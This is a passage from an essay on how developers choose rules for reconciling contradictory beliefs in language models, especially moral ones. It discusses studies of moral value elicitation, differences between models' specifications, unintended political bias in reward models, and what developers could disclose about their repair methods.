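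Everaere and colleagues point out that ordinary databases have no preferences about the result, so the problem does not arise for them. The same is true of samples from a model, but people who write web pages hoping to influence future models do have preferences. They can also use the simpler method of publishing the same claim on a thousand websites. The theorems do not cover this because they assume a fixed number of sources, and even drastic distance does not protect against it if each copy counts as a source.

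### When the choice is empirical

The best argument that the choice of rule carries no value judgments rests on the result that common merging operators are maximum likelihood estimators for particular patterns of error. On this view, a developer who studies a model's mistakes and chooses the operator that matches them is solving a statistical problem, without drawing on moral preferences.

For facts with checkable answers, this is largely right. Someone who wants accurate beliefs about birds can try several rules on questions with known answers and keep the one that does best. Two kinds of judgment remain. The developer has to assume that the pattern of error is similar on questions nobody has checked, and the most probable answer may not be the best one to give when one error is much worse than the other, as with the drug. But developers can keep these judgments separate from the statistics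 by estimating probabilities first and weighing the harm of each error afterwards.

The argument fails for moral beliefs because developers have no agreed answers to test against. Even if moral claims are objectively true or false, as some philosophers hold, a developer still needs answers that people on different sides would accept. A model can resolve the contradiction about lying by keeping either the principle or the judgment about the woman, and no observation would show which choice was more accurate.

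*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that predict one another, to moral questions. On a sample of 2,024 everyday moral judgments, the method reached at least 81% accuracy with all four models tested. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense moral questions, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant.

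"Accuracy" here mostly means agreement with crowdworkers. The first dataset's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, not a standard for what people should think. Annotators in the United States, Canada and the UK labeled the other questions, whose creators discarded items on which the annotators did not largely agree. The scores therefore show that a model can recover widely shared judgments from what it has already learned. They provide little evidence about how it should resolve a conflict that divides people, because the test leaves out many such conflicts.

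Another of their tests, on the human rights of 213 groups, mixes moral claims with factual ones, such as that members of a group "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". The test counts agreement with this statement as a sign of bias, even if the statement is true of the group.

Models from different developers settle conflicts between values differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models questions that forced a choice between two legitimate values. In more than 70,000 of about 300,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially. Their priorities differed, though each set could be perfectly consistent. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency.

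### Values that nobody chose

The clearest evidence for the third claim comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), in which Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. Reward models score answers during the training of other models. The researchers used four sets of facts and three sizes of model, then tested the results on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Unexpectedly, the left-leaning statements received higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of fact set and model size.

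The researchers had removed the little political content they found in the facts, and differences in writing style explained the result for only one of the four sets. The effect also varied by subject, with right-leaning statements scoring higher on taxes. Its cause is unknown. The models may have learned something about factual claims that one side accepts more often, or a pattern unrelated to truth.

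*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a similar problem in training on examples of preferred answers. Models trained on answers that expressed values such as open-mindedness or justice also validated users more. Ordinary preference datasets already contain such values, so developers who use them only to teach a model to follow instructions may also change its behaviour in other ways.

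Both results show effects that developers did not intend. An unintended political effect is not a political judgment, since nobody decided on it. Developers make that judgment when they learn of the effect and either correct it or leave it in place. They need not be unaware of such effects. Phan and colleagues identified the weak point in their own definition of balance, and anyone who writes a priority into a constitution knows it is there.

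### What a developer could disclose

Outsiders can examine a repair rule only if they know what it is. For each consistency method, a developer could publish:

- the sources that the method treats as true, and the reason for trusting each one
- the rules that the method may never break, with moral and political rules listed separately from factual ones
- the weight on consistency, the thresholds for accepting a belief, and the data used to tune them
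- the way the method counts sources, including copies of the same text, and whether it minimises total or worst-case dissatisfaction
- the relative costs it assigns to different errors, even if it treats them all as equal
- the test results that support the assumed pattern of error, and the subjects on which no such test was possible.

People and models can interpret written rules differently. When Zhang, Sleight and colleagues asked three models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published specification, each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Developers should therefore publish examples along with their written rules. They could repeat a repair with a different hard rule, weight or merging operator, and list the beliefs that change. The choice of rule hardly matters if only a few obscure facts about birds change, but if the model's views on drug safety or abortion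 change, outsiders will know which decisions to question.

Disclosure also makes the result easier to manipulate. Marie could plan her misreport only because she knew how the group would combine its wishes. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the full method but sharing the exact list of websites and their weights only with outside auditors.
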